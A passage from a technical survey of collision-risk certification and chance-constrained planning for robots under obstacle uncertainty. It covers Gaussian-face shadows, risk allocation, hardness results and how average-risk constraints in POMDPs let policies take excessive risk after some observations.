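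This slice is the free region, and everything outside it is the shadow. (The journal version's Theorem 5 calls the free region itself the shadow. The proof in the conference version has it the right way round.) The largest value of $\alpha^T x$ over the ellipsoid has a simple formula, so the whole construction comes down to one inequality. A point is in the shadow if

$$\mu^T x + r\sqrt{x^T \Sigma\, x} \ge 0$$

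The boundary is a conic section, usually a hyperbola. The hyperbola bends away from the face near its ends, where a small error in the angle moves the face furthest.

For example, consider a long crate with a front face 2 m wide. The fit leaves independent errors with standard deviations of 5 cm in the distance to the middle of the face and 5 cm per metre in the face's slope. In this example, the fit also fixes the coefficient of distance at 1, as an ordinary regression of distance on sideways position does, so only two coefficients are uncertain and $r$ for a 1% shadow falls to 3.03. The table compares this shadow with the region of points that each have at least a 1% probability of being inside the crate. The last column gives the exact probability that the crate reaches a path that follows each region's edge from one end of the face to the other.

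| Region | Margin at the middle | Margin at the ends | Risk along the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% shadow | 15 cm | 21 cm | 0.4% |
| Points with at least 1% probability | 12 cm | 16 cm | 2.7% |

The crate can reach the path at the left end by tilting one way, at the right end by tilting the other way, and in the middle by being closer than it seems. Each event has a probability of 1%, but they only partly overlap, so a robot that respects the limit at every point runs nearly three times that risk over the whole path. The shadow overestimates the risk, because its ellipsoid also excludes faces that are much farther from the robot than they seem, which could never cause a collision.

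An obstacle with several faces is the intersection of their half-planes, so the intersection of the faces' shadows contains the obstacle if each shadow contains its half-plane. By the union bound, the probability that any shadow fails to do so is at most the sum of the faces' risks. Axelrod and colleagues divide the obstacle's risk limit equally among its faces, so each side of a four-sided crate gets a quarter of it.

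An equal split wastes risk if the robot passes only in front of the crate. The entire plane is a zero-risk shadow for any face, so a planner can use it for the other three faces and assign the whole risk limit to the front. The journal version lists different risk levels for different faces as future work. The same reasoning applies to a face the camera can't see. With almost no information about the crate's rear, that face's shadow is the entire plane, and the crate's shadow becomes a strip that extends backwards from the front face without end. In the storage hall, the near crate's rear face is one side of the gap, so this strip would block the short route until the robot had a better view or a trustworthy assumption about how deep crates are.

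### Finding the smallest provable risk

The same trajectory can avoid one shadow of an obstacle and cut through another with the same ε, so whether the proof succeeds depends on which shadow is chosen. Axelrod and colleagues search for the best shadow of each obstacle by bisection. Their construction gives nested shadows that grow as ε shrinks. The algorithm takes the ε in the middle of the possible range and checks whether its shadow touches $V$. If it does, ε has to be larger, and otherwise ε can be smaller. Each check halves the range, and the search ends when the shadow almost touches the robot's path.

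The algorithm does this separately for each obstacle and adds up the results:

$$P(\text{collision}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_n$$

(The journal version's Lemma 2 gives this sum as the probability of avoiding a collision, which is a slip. The conference version states it correctly.)

Obstacles far from the path get very large shadows with a negligible ε, so they add almost nothing to the total risk bound. This is risk allocation over obstacles instead of time steps, and it is easier because the trajectory already determines how much risk to assign each obstacle. Axelrod and colleagues claim that the tightness of their bound does not depend on the number of obstacles. That holds for distant obstacles, but the risks from several obstacles close to the path still add up, and the sum counts some risk twice if their errors are related.

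In the experiment, a trajectory wound between obstacles of different sizes in a plane. No set of shadows could certify it when the risk was split equally among the obstacles. When the algorithm instead searched separately for each obstacle, it proved a collision probability of at most 0.0022%, using six collision checks per obstacle. Repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1 would take 16 checks to get below that value, so the program presumably searched on another scale, such as the size of the ellipsoid.

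Simulation would need far more computation to establish the same figure, since about 450,000 simulated drives produce only ten collisions at a risk of 0.0022%. The computation required grows in proportion to 1/ε for simulation but only with the logarithm of 1/ε for bisection. Axelrod and colleagues mention a sampling method that uses special techniques for rare events but still took seconds for a simple trajectory at a risk of 1%.

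The output is also easy to check because it is a list of shadows, each with its ε. A second, much simpler computer can confirm that the path misses every shadow and that the risks add up to less than the limit, without relying on the planner. The check still depends on the belief, so if a constant camera bias makes the shadows wrong, the second computer will not detect the error.

### When every shadow covers the whole world

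A robot can usually lower its risk by keeping farther from obstacles, but Axelrod and colleagues found that under their noise model, distance cannot lower the risk below some threshold ε*. Below ε*, the only shadow is all of space, so no path is safe enough.

For a single face the threshold has a short formula. At a place $x$, the quantity $\alpha^T x$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu^T x$ and variance $x^T\Sigma\,x$. The obstacle covers $x$ if this quantity is at least zero, so

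$$P(x \text{ is inside the obstacle}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^T x}{\sqrt{x^T \Sigma\, x}}\right)$$

where Φ is the Gaussian distribution function, as before. The safest place is the one that makes the fraction as negative as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fraction can't go below $-\sqrt{\mu^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu}$, and it reaches that value at $x = -\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Therefore

$$\varepsilon^* = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\mu^T \Sigma^{-1} \mu}\right)$$

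A region that leaves out some point $x$ fails to contain the obstacle whenever the obstacle covers $x$, and this has a probability of at least ε* everywhere. A shadow with a smaller ε therefore can't leave out any point. (If $-\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ has a negative last coordinate, it doesn't correspond to a physical place, and the true threshold is higher.)

The square root measures how many standard deviations separate the mean coefficients from zero. In the plane, a value of 3 gives an ε* of Φ(−3), or about 0.14%. A robot with a limit of 0.1% then can't use this face to prove any place safe, even one across the hall.

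The ellipsoid construction fails much sooner. Once the ellipsoid contains the origin, the cone around it is the whole coefficient space and no free region remains. This happens when $r$ reaches 3, and a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $3^2$ with probability 2.9%. In three-dimensional space, where a face has four coefficients, this probability is 6.1%. In the plane, for limits between 0.14% and 2.9%, a usable shadow exists but the construction can't produce it.

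Step 2 causes the difference. Just before the ellipsoid reaches the origin, the cone around it is almost a half-space and has a probability of 99.86%, but the construction counts only the 97.1% inside the ellipsoid. Axelrod and colleagues prove that tight shadows correspond exactly to convex cones of coefficients, so a method that computed the probability of the cone would remove the difference. They leave better approximations of that probability to future work.

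Even above both thresholds, the free region can be bounded on all sides. This happens when the face's direction is so uncertain that the robot might hit the face if it moved far enough in any direction. The robot can then be certified safe only while it stays near its current position.

The threshold comes from the noise model. A Gaussian belief over all the coefficients gives some probability to both α and −α, and −α puts the obstacle on the opposite side of the same line. Axelrod and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a depth camera observing points behind itself, which most depth cameras can't do. The 2 m crate had no threshold because fixing the coefficient of distance at 1 keeps the obstacle on the far side of its face. Fixing this coefficient loses nothing if the camera sees the face roughly head-on, but it works badly if the face runs almost along the line of sight.

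### Faster shadows for objects of known shape

Sometimes the robot recognises an object and knows its shape, so only its position is uncertain. *Fast Certification of Collision Probability Bounds with Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (Dawson, Hofmann and Williams, 2020) gives the example of a factory forklift for which the robot has a 3D model. The paper assumes a Gaussian error in position and none in orientation. The ellipsoid then lies in ordinary space and contains the displacement from the expected position with probability 1 − ε. The shadow is the region produced by moving every point of the object's shape by every displacement in the ellipsoid.

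Such a shadow exists for any ε above zero. Unlike most shadows of Gaussian faces, it is also convex whenever the object is, and standard software checks convex shapes for collisions in about a microsecond or less. Dawson and colleagues compute a bound in less than 200 microseconds per obstacle, compared with 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds for earlier methods that handle similarly complex shapes. Even at 100 milliseconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 2 m before the computation finishes.

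The bounds are loose. In a test with a robot arm among three obstacles, the proven limit on the collision probability was 16.1%, while a million simulated trials gave 1.2%. The method counts every case in which an obstacle leaves its shadow as a possible collision, even if the obstacle moves away from the arm. Dawson and colleagues therefore added a second search, which extends the shadow on the side facing away from the robot until it hits something else. The new bound is the average of $\varepsilon_1$ from the first search and $\varepsilon_2$ from the second. This lowered the limit to 8.1%, still almost seven times the simulated rate. Because $\varepsilon_2$ can't be negative, the average is at least $\varepsilon_1/2$, so the second search could hardly have lowered the limit further. The relative error also grows as the true risk falls, which is a weakness in a method meant to prove that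 collisions are rare.

The gap in the storage hall shows how much the shape of a shadow matters. With the same 5 cm standard deviation as before, now in every horizontal direction, and the same 20 cm of clearance, three valid calculations give very different results:

| Method | Proven risk in the gap |
|---|---|
| Adding up the risk at 20 time steps | 0.13% |
| Crates grown by 20 cm in every direction | 0.067% |
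| Everything beyond a straight line 20 cm in front of each crate | 0.006% |

The region behind the straight line is also a shadow. It fails to contain the crate only if the crate is more than 20 cm nearer to the robot than it seems, so errors in other directions don't matter. For a robot driving straight past, this gives a risk bound about ten times tighter than the grown crate does. A path that wraps around a crate would need several such lines, one for each side, and their risks would add up.

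### Shadows inside a trajectory optimiser

Dawson and colleagues check one pose of the robot at a time. Dawson, Jasour and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles*, use the same shadows to plan whole movements. As the robot's joints move slightly, the point where the shadow touches the robot moves too, and a formula gives the resulting change in ε. An optimiser can use this to work out which way to bend the path. They tested the method in simulation in two scenes, one with a limit of 1% over the whole movement and one with a limit of 10%. These were the actual collision probabilities:

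| Planner | First scene (limit 1%) | Second scene (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 59.2% | 18.9% |
| Estimates risk from samples | 20.9% | 9.2% |
| Uses shadows | 0.48% | 1.65% |

The sampling planner had estimated that its path met the 1% limit, but it used too few samples to detect risks that small. The shadow planner met both limits, but in the first scene its path was almost twice as long as the path planned without accounting for uncertainty.

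Some of this caution is unnecessary, because the optimiser adds up the risk over time steps as well as obstacles, which brings back the double counting. With the simple, nested shadows, the risk from each obstacle over the whole path is its largest value at any step. This doesn't hold for the extended shadows, which aren't nested because the direction of the extension depends on the robot's pose. The optimiser also checks the path only at its time steps, and the first scene had ten.

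All of these guarantees assume that the robot follows its path exactly. Dawson, Jasour and colleagues (2023), in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for High-DOF Robots in Uncertain Environments*, tested what happens when it doesn't. In one simulation, a car had to park between two others with a collision probability of at most 20%. Each car's position had an error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The planner that considered only the parked cars' errors produced a path with an actual risk of 22.8%. In a second task, with a robot arm on a moving base and a limit of 5%, the risk was 5.1%. These overruns are small, probably because the loose shadows left room that absorbed much of the steering error, but the method doesn't ensure that there will be enough room.

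Dawson and colleagues therefore divide the risk limit into two parts. One part, δ, limits the obstacle risk, and the other, γ, limits the chance that the robot strays onto a path where that risk exceeds δ. The total risk is then at most γ + δ. This change reduced the risk to 15.5% in the parking task and to 0.7% for the arm. The new method covers more kinds of error, but it no longer gives a strict proof because it assumes that risk changes linearly as the robot leaves its path, which is only roughly true.

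### Searching for a safe path

A fast certificate can also guide the choice of path. Axelrod and colleagues build it into the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), a common planning algorithm. An RRT starts from the robot's position, repeatedly picks a random point, and grows a branch towards it from the nearest part of the tree if the branch hits nothing. Their version, Safe-RRT, computes the risk of the whole path from the start to the tip of the new branch, and keeps the branch only if that risk is within the limit. A single point of the path determines the risk from each obstacle, so the algorithm only has to check the new branch and compare it with the worst point so far for each obstacle.

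In the demonstration, a point-sized robot had to leave a box through either a wide exit or a narrow one, with its collision probability limited to 0.5%. The search tree grew out through the wide exit, and the final path had a certified collision probability below 0.26%. Trying thousands of branches doesn't weaken the guarantee, because every certificate is based on the same belief and the search adds no information about the true obstacles.

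Safe-RRT never returns a path above the risk limit, but it may fail to find one below it. The ordinary RRT is probabilistically complete: if a path exists, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the search goes on. Axelrod and colleagues believe that their version lacks this property. Unlike in an ordinary search, it matters how the robot reached a point, because a riskier route there leaves less of the limit for the rest of the path.

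*Generalizing Multi-Objective Search via Objective-Aggregation Functions*, by Peer, Weiss and colleagues (2025), gives a small example in which a normal search would discard the safer path. Two routes lead to the same halfway point, one with a 30% risk of collision and one with a 20% risk. The only way on from there passes close to an obstacle, with a 90% risk. A normal search would keep only the 20% route. But the 30% route risks hitting the same obstacle as the last stretch does, and the shadow that the last stretch cuts into already accounts for that risk, so the total is 90%. The 20% route risks hitting a different obstacle, so its total is 92%.

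A planner therefore has to remember which obstacles each partial path has already come close to, and the number of combinations can double with every obstacle. Shimanuki and Axelrod (2021), in *Hardness of Motion Planning with Obstacle Uncertainty in 2 Dimensions*, proved that safe planning among obstacles with Gaussian faces is NP-hard in the number of obstacles, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem remains NP-hard if the robot may only use a given network of paths. This matters because planners for known obstacles commonly build such a network first and then search it quickly. *Hardness of 3D Motion Planning Under Obstacle Uncertainty* proves the corresponding result in three dimensions by turning the logic problem 3-SAT into a choice between paths.

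*A Simple, but NP-Hard, Motion Planning Problem* had already shown that a related problem, finding the path that crosses the fewest obstacles, is NP-hard. An example is finding the route through a building that requires opening the fewest doors. There too, each obstacle counts only once, even if the path crosses it again.

Checking a given path remains fast, so none of this affects the certificates. Finding the path with the least risk is difficult, but the hard cases may be rare. *Efficient Motion Planning under Obstacle Uncertainty with Local Dependencies* (Axelrod and Shimanuki, 2022) identifies a parameter that controls how hard a case is. Experiments in the paper suggest that this parameter is small in many practical problems, and the paper gives an algorithm that exploits this.

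Peer and colleagues look for the best trade-offs between a path's length and its risk. Their search keeps a separate risk for every obstacle while a path is incomplete, and combines these into a single number only when comparing the path with finished ones. It can then discard any partial path that is already both longer and riskier than a finished one. In a plane with 12 uncertain rectangles, this was up to 5,000 times faster than a search that treated each obstacle's risk as a separate goal throughout. For a five-jointed arm reaching into a cluttered refrigerator, it found all the best trade-offs in 152 seconds, while the other search had not finished at its limit of 1,500 seconds. Two and a half minutes is too slow for a robot that has to react, but acceptable for a movement planned in advance, such as that of the surgical robot inside the chest cavity in their third test.

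The search combines the obstacles' risks by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each one, which requires the errors to be independent. The union bound, which adds the risks instead, doesn't need that assumption and is only slightly more conservative when the risks are small.

A more serious problem is how Peer and colleagues define the risk of a shadow. They bound the probability of a collision at a single robot configuration, then take the highest value along the path. If a box has independent errors in its width and height, a path around its corner may have a 1% risk beside the box and another 1% above it. The highest value is 1%, but the path's risk is almost 2%. The method is sound only if each shadow's risk is the probability that any part of the obstacle lies outside it, as in the original definition.

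## Safety on average, and how a policy can exploit it

A fixed trajectory has a single collision probability, but the risk of a policy varies with what the robot observes. The simplest way to get one number out of this is to take an average. A policy has average safety if

$$P(\text{collision}) = \sum_{o} P(o)\,P(\text{collision} \mid o) \le \varepsilon$$

where $o$ is a sequence of observations that the robot might receive while following the policy. The sum weights the risk on each kind of day by how often such days occur. If a robot with a 1% limit crosses the storage hall a thousand times, its operator should expect at most ten collisions, provided that the model is right about the sensor and the crates.

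### Two models that limit an average

A constrained POMDP adds a cost for each action in each state. The cost could be energy, wheel wear or time spent too close to a person. The policy has to keep the expected total cost, calculated from the starting belief $b_0$, within a limit $\hat c$:

$$V_C(b_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \hat c$$

The discount factor γ is usually a little below one, so later costs count for less. Discounting is more appropriate for money than for safety, because with γ = 0.95, a collision a hundred steps ahead counts only 0.6% as much as a collision now.

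A chance-constrained POMDP limits the probability of failure instead. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived the quantity it uses, the execution risk, which is the probability that the robot is in collision now or will be at some later step of the plan. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, extend it to continuous positions and measurements. For discrete observations it follows the recursion

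$$er(b) = r(b) + \big(1 - r(b)\big)\sum_{o} P(o \mid b^{\text{safe}}, a)\; er(b_o)$$

Here $r(b)$ is the probability that the robot is currently in collision, and $b^{\text{safe}}$ is the belief $b$ with the collision states removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Starting from $b^{\text{safe}}$, the robot takes the policy's action $a$, receives an observation $o$ and arrives at a new belief $b_o$, where the same formula applies. At the last step the formula reduces to $r(b)$.

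Suppose the robot has a 2% chance of having hit the near crate by the time it reaches the gap. If it hasn't, its next reading is "wide" 90% of the time, after which the remaining risk is 0.5%, and "tight" 10% of the time, after which the remaining risk is 5%. The execution risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05), or 2.93%.

The factor $1 - r(b)$ limits each run to one counted collision. A constrained POMDP that assigns a cost of 1 to every step in collision would count a five-step collision five times, so the same numerical limit would be much stricter. In *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, Alyassi and Khonji (2023) plan highway manoeuvres around unpredictable drivers. They note that replacing a probability with this kind of expected cost keeps the plan within the limit but makes it perform worse. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) treats the first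 failure as the end of the mission. If that failure has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the undiscounted expected cost equals the probability of failure.

### Flipping a coin

A risk limit that applies only at the start allows low risk in some runs to offset high risk in others. Axelrod and colleagues give the example of a robot that flips a fair coin to choose between two plans. On heads it follows a risky plan with a collision probability of 1.5ε, and on tails a cautious one with a probability of 0.5ε. Its average risk is exactly ε, the allowed limit, so the policy is safe on average. After heads, however, the collision probability is known to be 1.5 times the limit, and the flip provided no information about the obstacles to justify the extra risk.

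An optimiser may choose such a policy because it is faster on average. Suppose the risk limit is 1%, the short route takes 20 seconds with a 1.5% risk, and the long route takes 60 seconds with a 0.5% risk. Without the coin, the robot has to take the long route every time, but with it the robot averages 40 seconds and still meets the limit. In general, the best policy for a constrained POMDP may have to randomise, as Ho and colleagues point out in the paper discussed below.

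Banning random choices would not prevent this, because sensor noise also provides randomness. Depth readings scatter by centimetres, so whether a reading is an odd or even number of millimetres is effectively random. A policy that takes the short route on odd readings and the long route on even ones is still deterministic, because it assigns one action to each observation. The definition of average safety does not require the observation to be related to the risk.

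In a much more extreme split, a policy with a 1% limit could drive into a crate on one reading in a hundred, as long as it took no risk on the other ninety-nine. Average safety still limits how often the risk can be large. At most a tenth of runs can have a risk of 10ε or more, since otherwise the average would exceed ε.

### The rover that enters the rocky tunnel

A coin is an artificial example, but an informative observation can have the same effect. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a rover that must choose between two tunnels in a cave. Rocky ground damages its wheels, at a cost of 10, and smooth ground costs nothing. The expected total cost must not exceed 5. At the start there is a 50% probability that tunnel A is rocky, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time. Going through A earns a reward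 of 12 on either kind of ground. Committing to tunnel B at the start earns 10 at an expected cost of 5.

If the rover heads for A, it gets a sensor report before it has to enter:

| Report | Probability of the report | Belief that A is rocky | Expected cost of entering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rocky" | 50% | 80% | 8 |
| "Smooth" | 50% | 20% | 2 |

The policy of entering A after either report has an expected cost of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is just within the limit. It earns 12, more than any other policy that meets the limit, so it is the optimal solution of the constrained POMDP. In half of all runs the rover therefore enters a tunnel that it believes is probably rocky, at an expected cost of 8, although it could still meet the limit of 5 by switching to B. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". (Their appendix gives the sensor an accuracy of 85%, which would make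 the two costs 8.5 and 1.5 and leave the average at 5.)

The rover's policy is deterministic and ignores the sensor's report, so it amounts to a fixed trajectory through A. That trajectory is acceptable on the information available at the start. The report then reveals something important, but a constraint on the average doesn't require the rover to respond to it. A chance constraint imposed at the start has the same weakness. If wheel damage counts as failure and the limit is 50%, entering A every time meets the limit, because the execution risk is 80% after one report and 20% after the other, which averages to exactly 50%.

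### Why replanning contradicts the plan

Planners for ordinary POMDPs rely on Bellman's principle, which holds that the rest of an optimal policy is also optimal for the problem that starts from whatever belief the robot has reached. A planner can therefore work backwards from the last decision and treat each belief separately.

With a limit on the average, this no longer works. Whether the rover may enter A after a "rocky" report depends on the cost of entering A after a "smooth" report. If that cost were 3 instead of 2, the average would be 5.5, and the rover could no longer enter A in both cases. The planner's decision in one branch therefore depends on another branch that, by then, can no longer happen. Ayton and Williams describe the same coupling for chance constraints. They avoid it with a stricter condition that the planner can check on each history separately. On small problems this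 typically reduced the reward by a few percent, and it let them plan for a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states in three minutes, though only with states that the robot can observe fully.

The coupling also makes the robot change its plan partway through. After a "rocky" report the rover has not yet incurred any cost, so if it plans again with the limit of 5, it picks B. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) describes this mismatch between what a robot plans to do later and what it will actually do. In Ho and colleagues' simulations of the cave, replanning at every step cut the average reward from 12 to 6.12, because the rover headed for A but abandoned it about half the time. Heading for B from the start would have earned 10. Most robots replan, so in practice they may avoid the self-destruction, but they then follow a policy that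 nobody chose and that can be worse than a simple alternative.

### A cost limit after every history

Ho and colleagues' solution is to apply the limit again after everything the robot does and observes. If $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost already incurred along a history $h_t$ of actions and observations, their recursively constrained POMDP requires

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t\, V_C(b_t) \le \hat c \quad \text{for every history } h_t \text{ that the policy can produce}$$

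After a "rocky" report, $W$ is zero and entering A would incur a cost of 8, so the rover may not enter. The best remaining policy commits to B at the start and earns 10. The coin flip also fails, because the limit must hold after heads.

This also restores Bellman's principle, provided the planner tracks both the belief and how much of the limit is left. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the constraint, there is an optimal one that doesn't randomise. Under a limit on the average, randomising was useful only because a cautious outcome could make up for a risky one. If every outcome has to meet the limit by itself, the robot can simply choose the best option that does.

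They compared their algorithm, ARCS, with CGCP, which finds near-optimal policies for ordinary constrained POMDPs, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step using the remaining limit. A run counts as a violation if the expected cost along its history exceeds the limit. The tiger task is the two-door problem with a limit on listening, and in RockSample a rover decides which rocks to visit.

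| Task | CGCP: violations | CGCP: reward | Replanning: violations | Replanning: reward | ARCS: violations | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | 0% | −5.75 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 0% | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 0% | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 0% | 6.61 |
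| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 0% | 1.03 |

The zeros for ARCS are expected, since it is the only one of the three designed to meet this criterion. CGCP shows self-destruction in every task, in a third to three quarters of runs, so the cave is not an isolated case. In the three-tunnel task, CGCP took the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even when it had observed rocks there. Replanning doesn't reliably fix this. Ho and colleagues write that it lowers the violation rate, but with four rocks it raised the rate from 51% to 78%.

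The stricter rule reduced the reward by between 2% (seven rocks) and 39% (eight rocks). Some of that loss comes from the search algorithm. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it had no effect, CGCP reached a reward of 24.0 on the seven-rock task in 1,000 seconds, while ARCS reached only 15.3. ARCS may also never finish, because showing that a policy stays within the limit forever can require an infinitely deep search.

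The constraint still limits an expected cost, so it doesn't address the uncertainty within each belief. $W$ records the expected cost at the time the rover acts, and later evidence doesn't change that record. If the rover enters A after a "smooth" report, the recorded cost is 2. If it then detects rocks under its wheels, the real cost is 10, but its remaining budget is still listed as 3. Ho and colleagues suggest that limits on a probability or on a risk measure may suit some applications better, and that these could use the same recursive form.

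### A risk limit from every belief

Santana and colleagues' algorithm, RAO\*, plans with execution risk. It builds a tree of beliefs by trying each action and listing every possible observation. It computes an optimistic estimate of the remaining risk for each branch and discards the branch if even that estimate is too high. It then returns the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO\* on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions. According to *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), researchers had also applied it to self-driving cars, but only under restrictions such as knowing the probabilities of the other vehicles' actions.

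Zhitnikov and Indelman describe RAO\* as enforcing the risk limit from every belief at which the robot still has a decision to make, not only the first. This rules out the coin flip, because the belief after heads has an execution risk of 1.5ε. It also keeps the rover out of tunnel A after a "rocky" report, because the 80% risk of damage exceeds the 50% limit.

The protection comes from this check at every belief, and RAO\*'s rule for discarding branches would not provide it. As Zhitnikov and Indelman restate the rule, when an action can lead to several observations with probabilities $w_i$, the immediate risk after observation $i$ has to satisfy

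$$r(b_i) \le \frac{1}{w_i}\left(\frac{\Delta - r(b)}{1 - r(b)} - \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\, r(b_j)\right)$$

where Δ is the risk limit at the belief before the action. Take two equally likely observations, no immediate risk before the action, a limit of ε, and a risk of 0.5ε after tails. The rule then allows a risk of 2 × (ε − 0.25ε) = 1.5ε after heads, which is exactly the coin-flip policy. The rule is a necessary condition for meeting the average limit, so it removes hopeless branches early, but the planner still has to check every action that survives.

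Restricting the search to deterministic policies can also rule out better solutions, since randomised policies can achieve more under an average limit. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) notes this restriction in RAO\*. Ayton and Williams defend deterministic policies as easier for people to interpret and to repeat if necessary. Computation is the larger obstacle. Alyassi and Khonji point out that methods of this kind have to list whole histories, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With two actions and three possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan has about 60 million histories.

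### Keeping the sequence of beliefs safe

Zhitnikov and Indelman argue that even a chance constraint applied at every belief is not strict enough, because it still averages over future observations. In their example, the robot must be safe with a probability of at least 70%. After its last action, it receives one of three equally likely observations, which put its probability of being safe at 10%, 100% and 100% respectively. The average is 70%, so the chance constraint allows the action even though the first observation would mean the robot is very likely unsafe.

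They propose a constraint with two levels. A belief is safe if it gives the robot a probability of at least δ of being in a safe state, and the whole sequence of beliefs has to be safe with high probability:

$$P\big(\,P(x_i \text{ is safe} \mid b_i) \ge \delta \ \text{ for every step } i\,\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The inner probability is over the true state, and the outer one is over the observations the robot will receive. (Zhitnikov and Indelman write ε for α, but here ε could be confused with the risk limit.) With α = 0, every possible sequence of observations must produce only safe beliefs, and the action in their example fails. The inner condition can also use a measure other than probability, such as the CVaR of how far the robot enters an obstacle.

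The example is a weaker objection than it looks, because the robot receives the three observations after it has acted and so could not have used them. When it chose the action, the risk was 30%, which the limit allowed. A bad observation afterwards only shows that something has gone wrong. By contrast, the robot with the coin and the rover in front of the rocky tunnel had the relevant observation before they acted.

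Treating these cases alike leads to odd results. If an action has a 0.01% risk of collision, δ is 99%, and the robot can't feel collisions, its belief afterwards still assigns 99.99% probability to being safe, and the action passes. If the robot also has a bump sensor that detects every collision, there is a 0.01% chance that it will learn it has crashed, and its belief will then assign 0% probability to being safe. With α = 0, the constraint forbids the action. The better sensor has made a low-risk action unacceptable, although the risk is the same. A small positive α avoids this but reopens the loophole. With α = 5%, a policy may take any risk on 5% of observation sequences, so it can flip a coin that comes up heads 5% of the time and take the risk only on heads.

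The constraint also limits the risk at each step separately, so the risk over a whole run can be much higher. A chance constraint limits the risk over the whole run, which is usually what the operator wants to know, so it gets harder to meet as the plan gets longer. Because Zhitnikov and Indelman's condition doesn't limit that risk, it doesn't get harder to meet, which they count as an advantage.

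The constraint has the advantage of being easy to check. With α = 0, the planner can discard an action as soon as one sampled observation leads to an unsafe belief, and an action that passes every sample needs no further check. With α = 5% and 100 sampled sequences, it can accept a policy after 95 successes or reject it after six failures. (The formula in the paper rejects it after five, which would exclude policies that exactly meet the limit.) These decisions are exact for the samples but not for the real distribution. A policy that fails on 1% of sequences has a 37% chance of passing all 100 samples. Zhitnikov and Indelman report that in simulation their algorithms were much faster than the chance-constrained baseline and had the same collision performance, which is evidence that the method is faster but not that it is safer.

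### When the average is what matters

For someone responsible for many robots, it may be right to limit the average risk. If a fleet makes 100,000 crossings a year with an average collision risk of 0.1%, the operator should expect 100 collisions, whether every crossing has a 0.1% risk or half have 0.15% and half have 0.05%. A regulator who counts collisions per crossing would see no difference either, and the uneven policy may be faster.

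Limiting the risk of every run can lead to more collisions than limiting the average risk. A policy with no risk on clear days and a 1% risk per run on the 5% of days with fog has an average risk of 0.05%, which means 50 collisions a year over 100,000 runs. On foggy days, it exceeds a limit of 0.1% per run. A policy with a 0.1% risk on every run meets that limit but has 100 collisions a year.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, also defend the mathematics. They start from an example by Moshe Haviv in which an average limit makes the decision-maker too cautious instead of too reckless. A process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time it ends up by chance in a place where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a choice between a safer option with a reward of 10 per step and an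 option with a reward of 20 per step that spends 10% of its time in bad states. Ten percent is below the limit, but the average over both halves would be 15%, so the policy has to take the safer option to make up for the 20% case, even though that case didn't occur.

Haviv took this as a violation of Bellman's principle. Chong and colleagues prove that the policy remains optimal at the later state if the limit there takes the other branches into account. In Haviv's example, the limit at the choice becomes 5%, which makes the safer option correct. The same calculation gives the rover a limit of 8 after a "rocky" report, because 8 there and 2 in the other branch average to 5. Replanning with a limit of 8 instead of 5 removes the contradiction with the original plan, but the rover still enters tunnel A, where it earns its 12 and drives into the rocks.

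Chong and colleagues concede that this is unsatisfactory. In another of their examples, a person has a tiny chance of winning the lottery and wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average. Someone who doesn't win and doesn't buy a yacht is broke 20% of the time, so a winner can be broke more often without breaking the limit. If the chance of winning is 1%, a winner would have to be broke 1,020% of the time for the average to reach 30%. That is impossible, so the limit doesn't constrain winners, and the optimal policy is to squander the winnings.

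This is the most serious objection to averaging for robots, because an average limit restricts the robot's actions less after rarer observations. A sensor reading that occurs once in a thousand runs under the model has almost no effect on the average, yet it may be the best warning the robot gets. The average also depends on the model having the correct probability for each observation. If tunnel A is rocky in 70% of real caves instead of 50%, the policy of always entering it has an expected cost of 7, and the rover ignores the reports that could have revealed this. A planetary rover also makes its journey only once, so no other runs can make up for a bad one.

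Haviv proposed instead that the limit should hold on every path. No policy can achieve this in his own example, because half the time the process ends up in the place with 20% bad states regardless of the decisions made. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should apply only to consequences that a decision can still affect. Policy safety, which requires the risk to stay within ε under every sequence of observations, has the same problem. If a robot learns that it is already skidding towards a crate, every action, including braking, may carry a risk above ε. The limit then rules out any policy that could ever get into that position.

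## Safety under every sequence of observations

Instead of limiting the average risk, Axelrod and colleagues limit the risk for each sequence of observations. In their definition, a policy π returns at each moment the whole trajectory that the robot will follow unless it learns something new. Let $A$ be the event that the robot hits an obstacle at any time while following π. The policy has policy safety if

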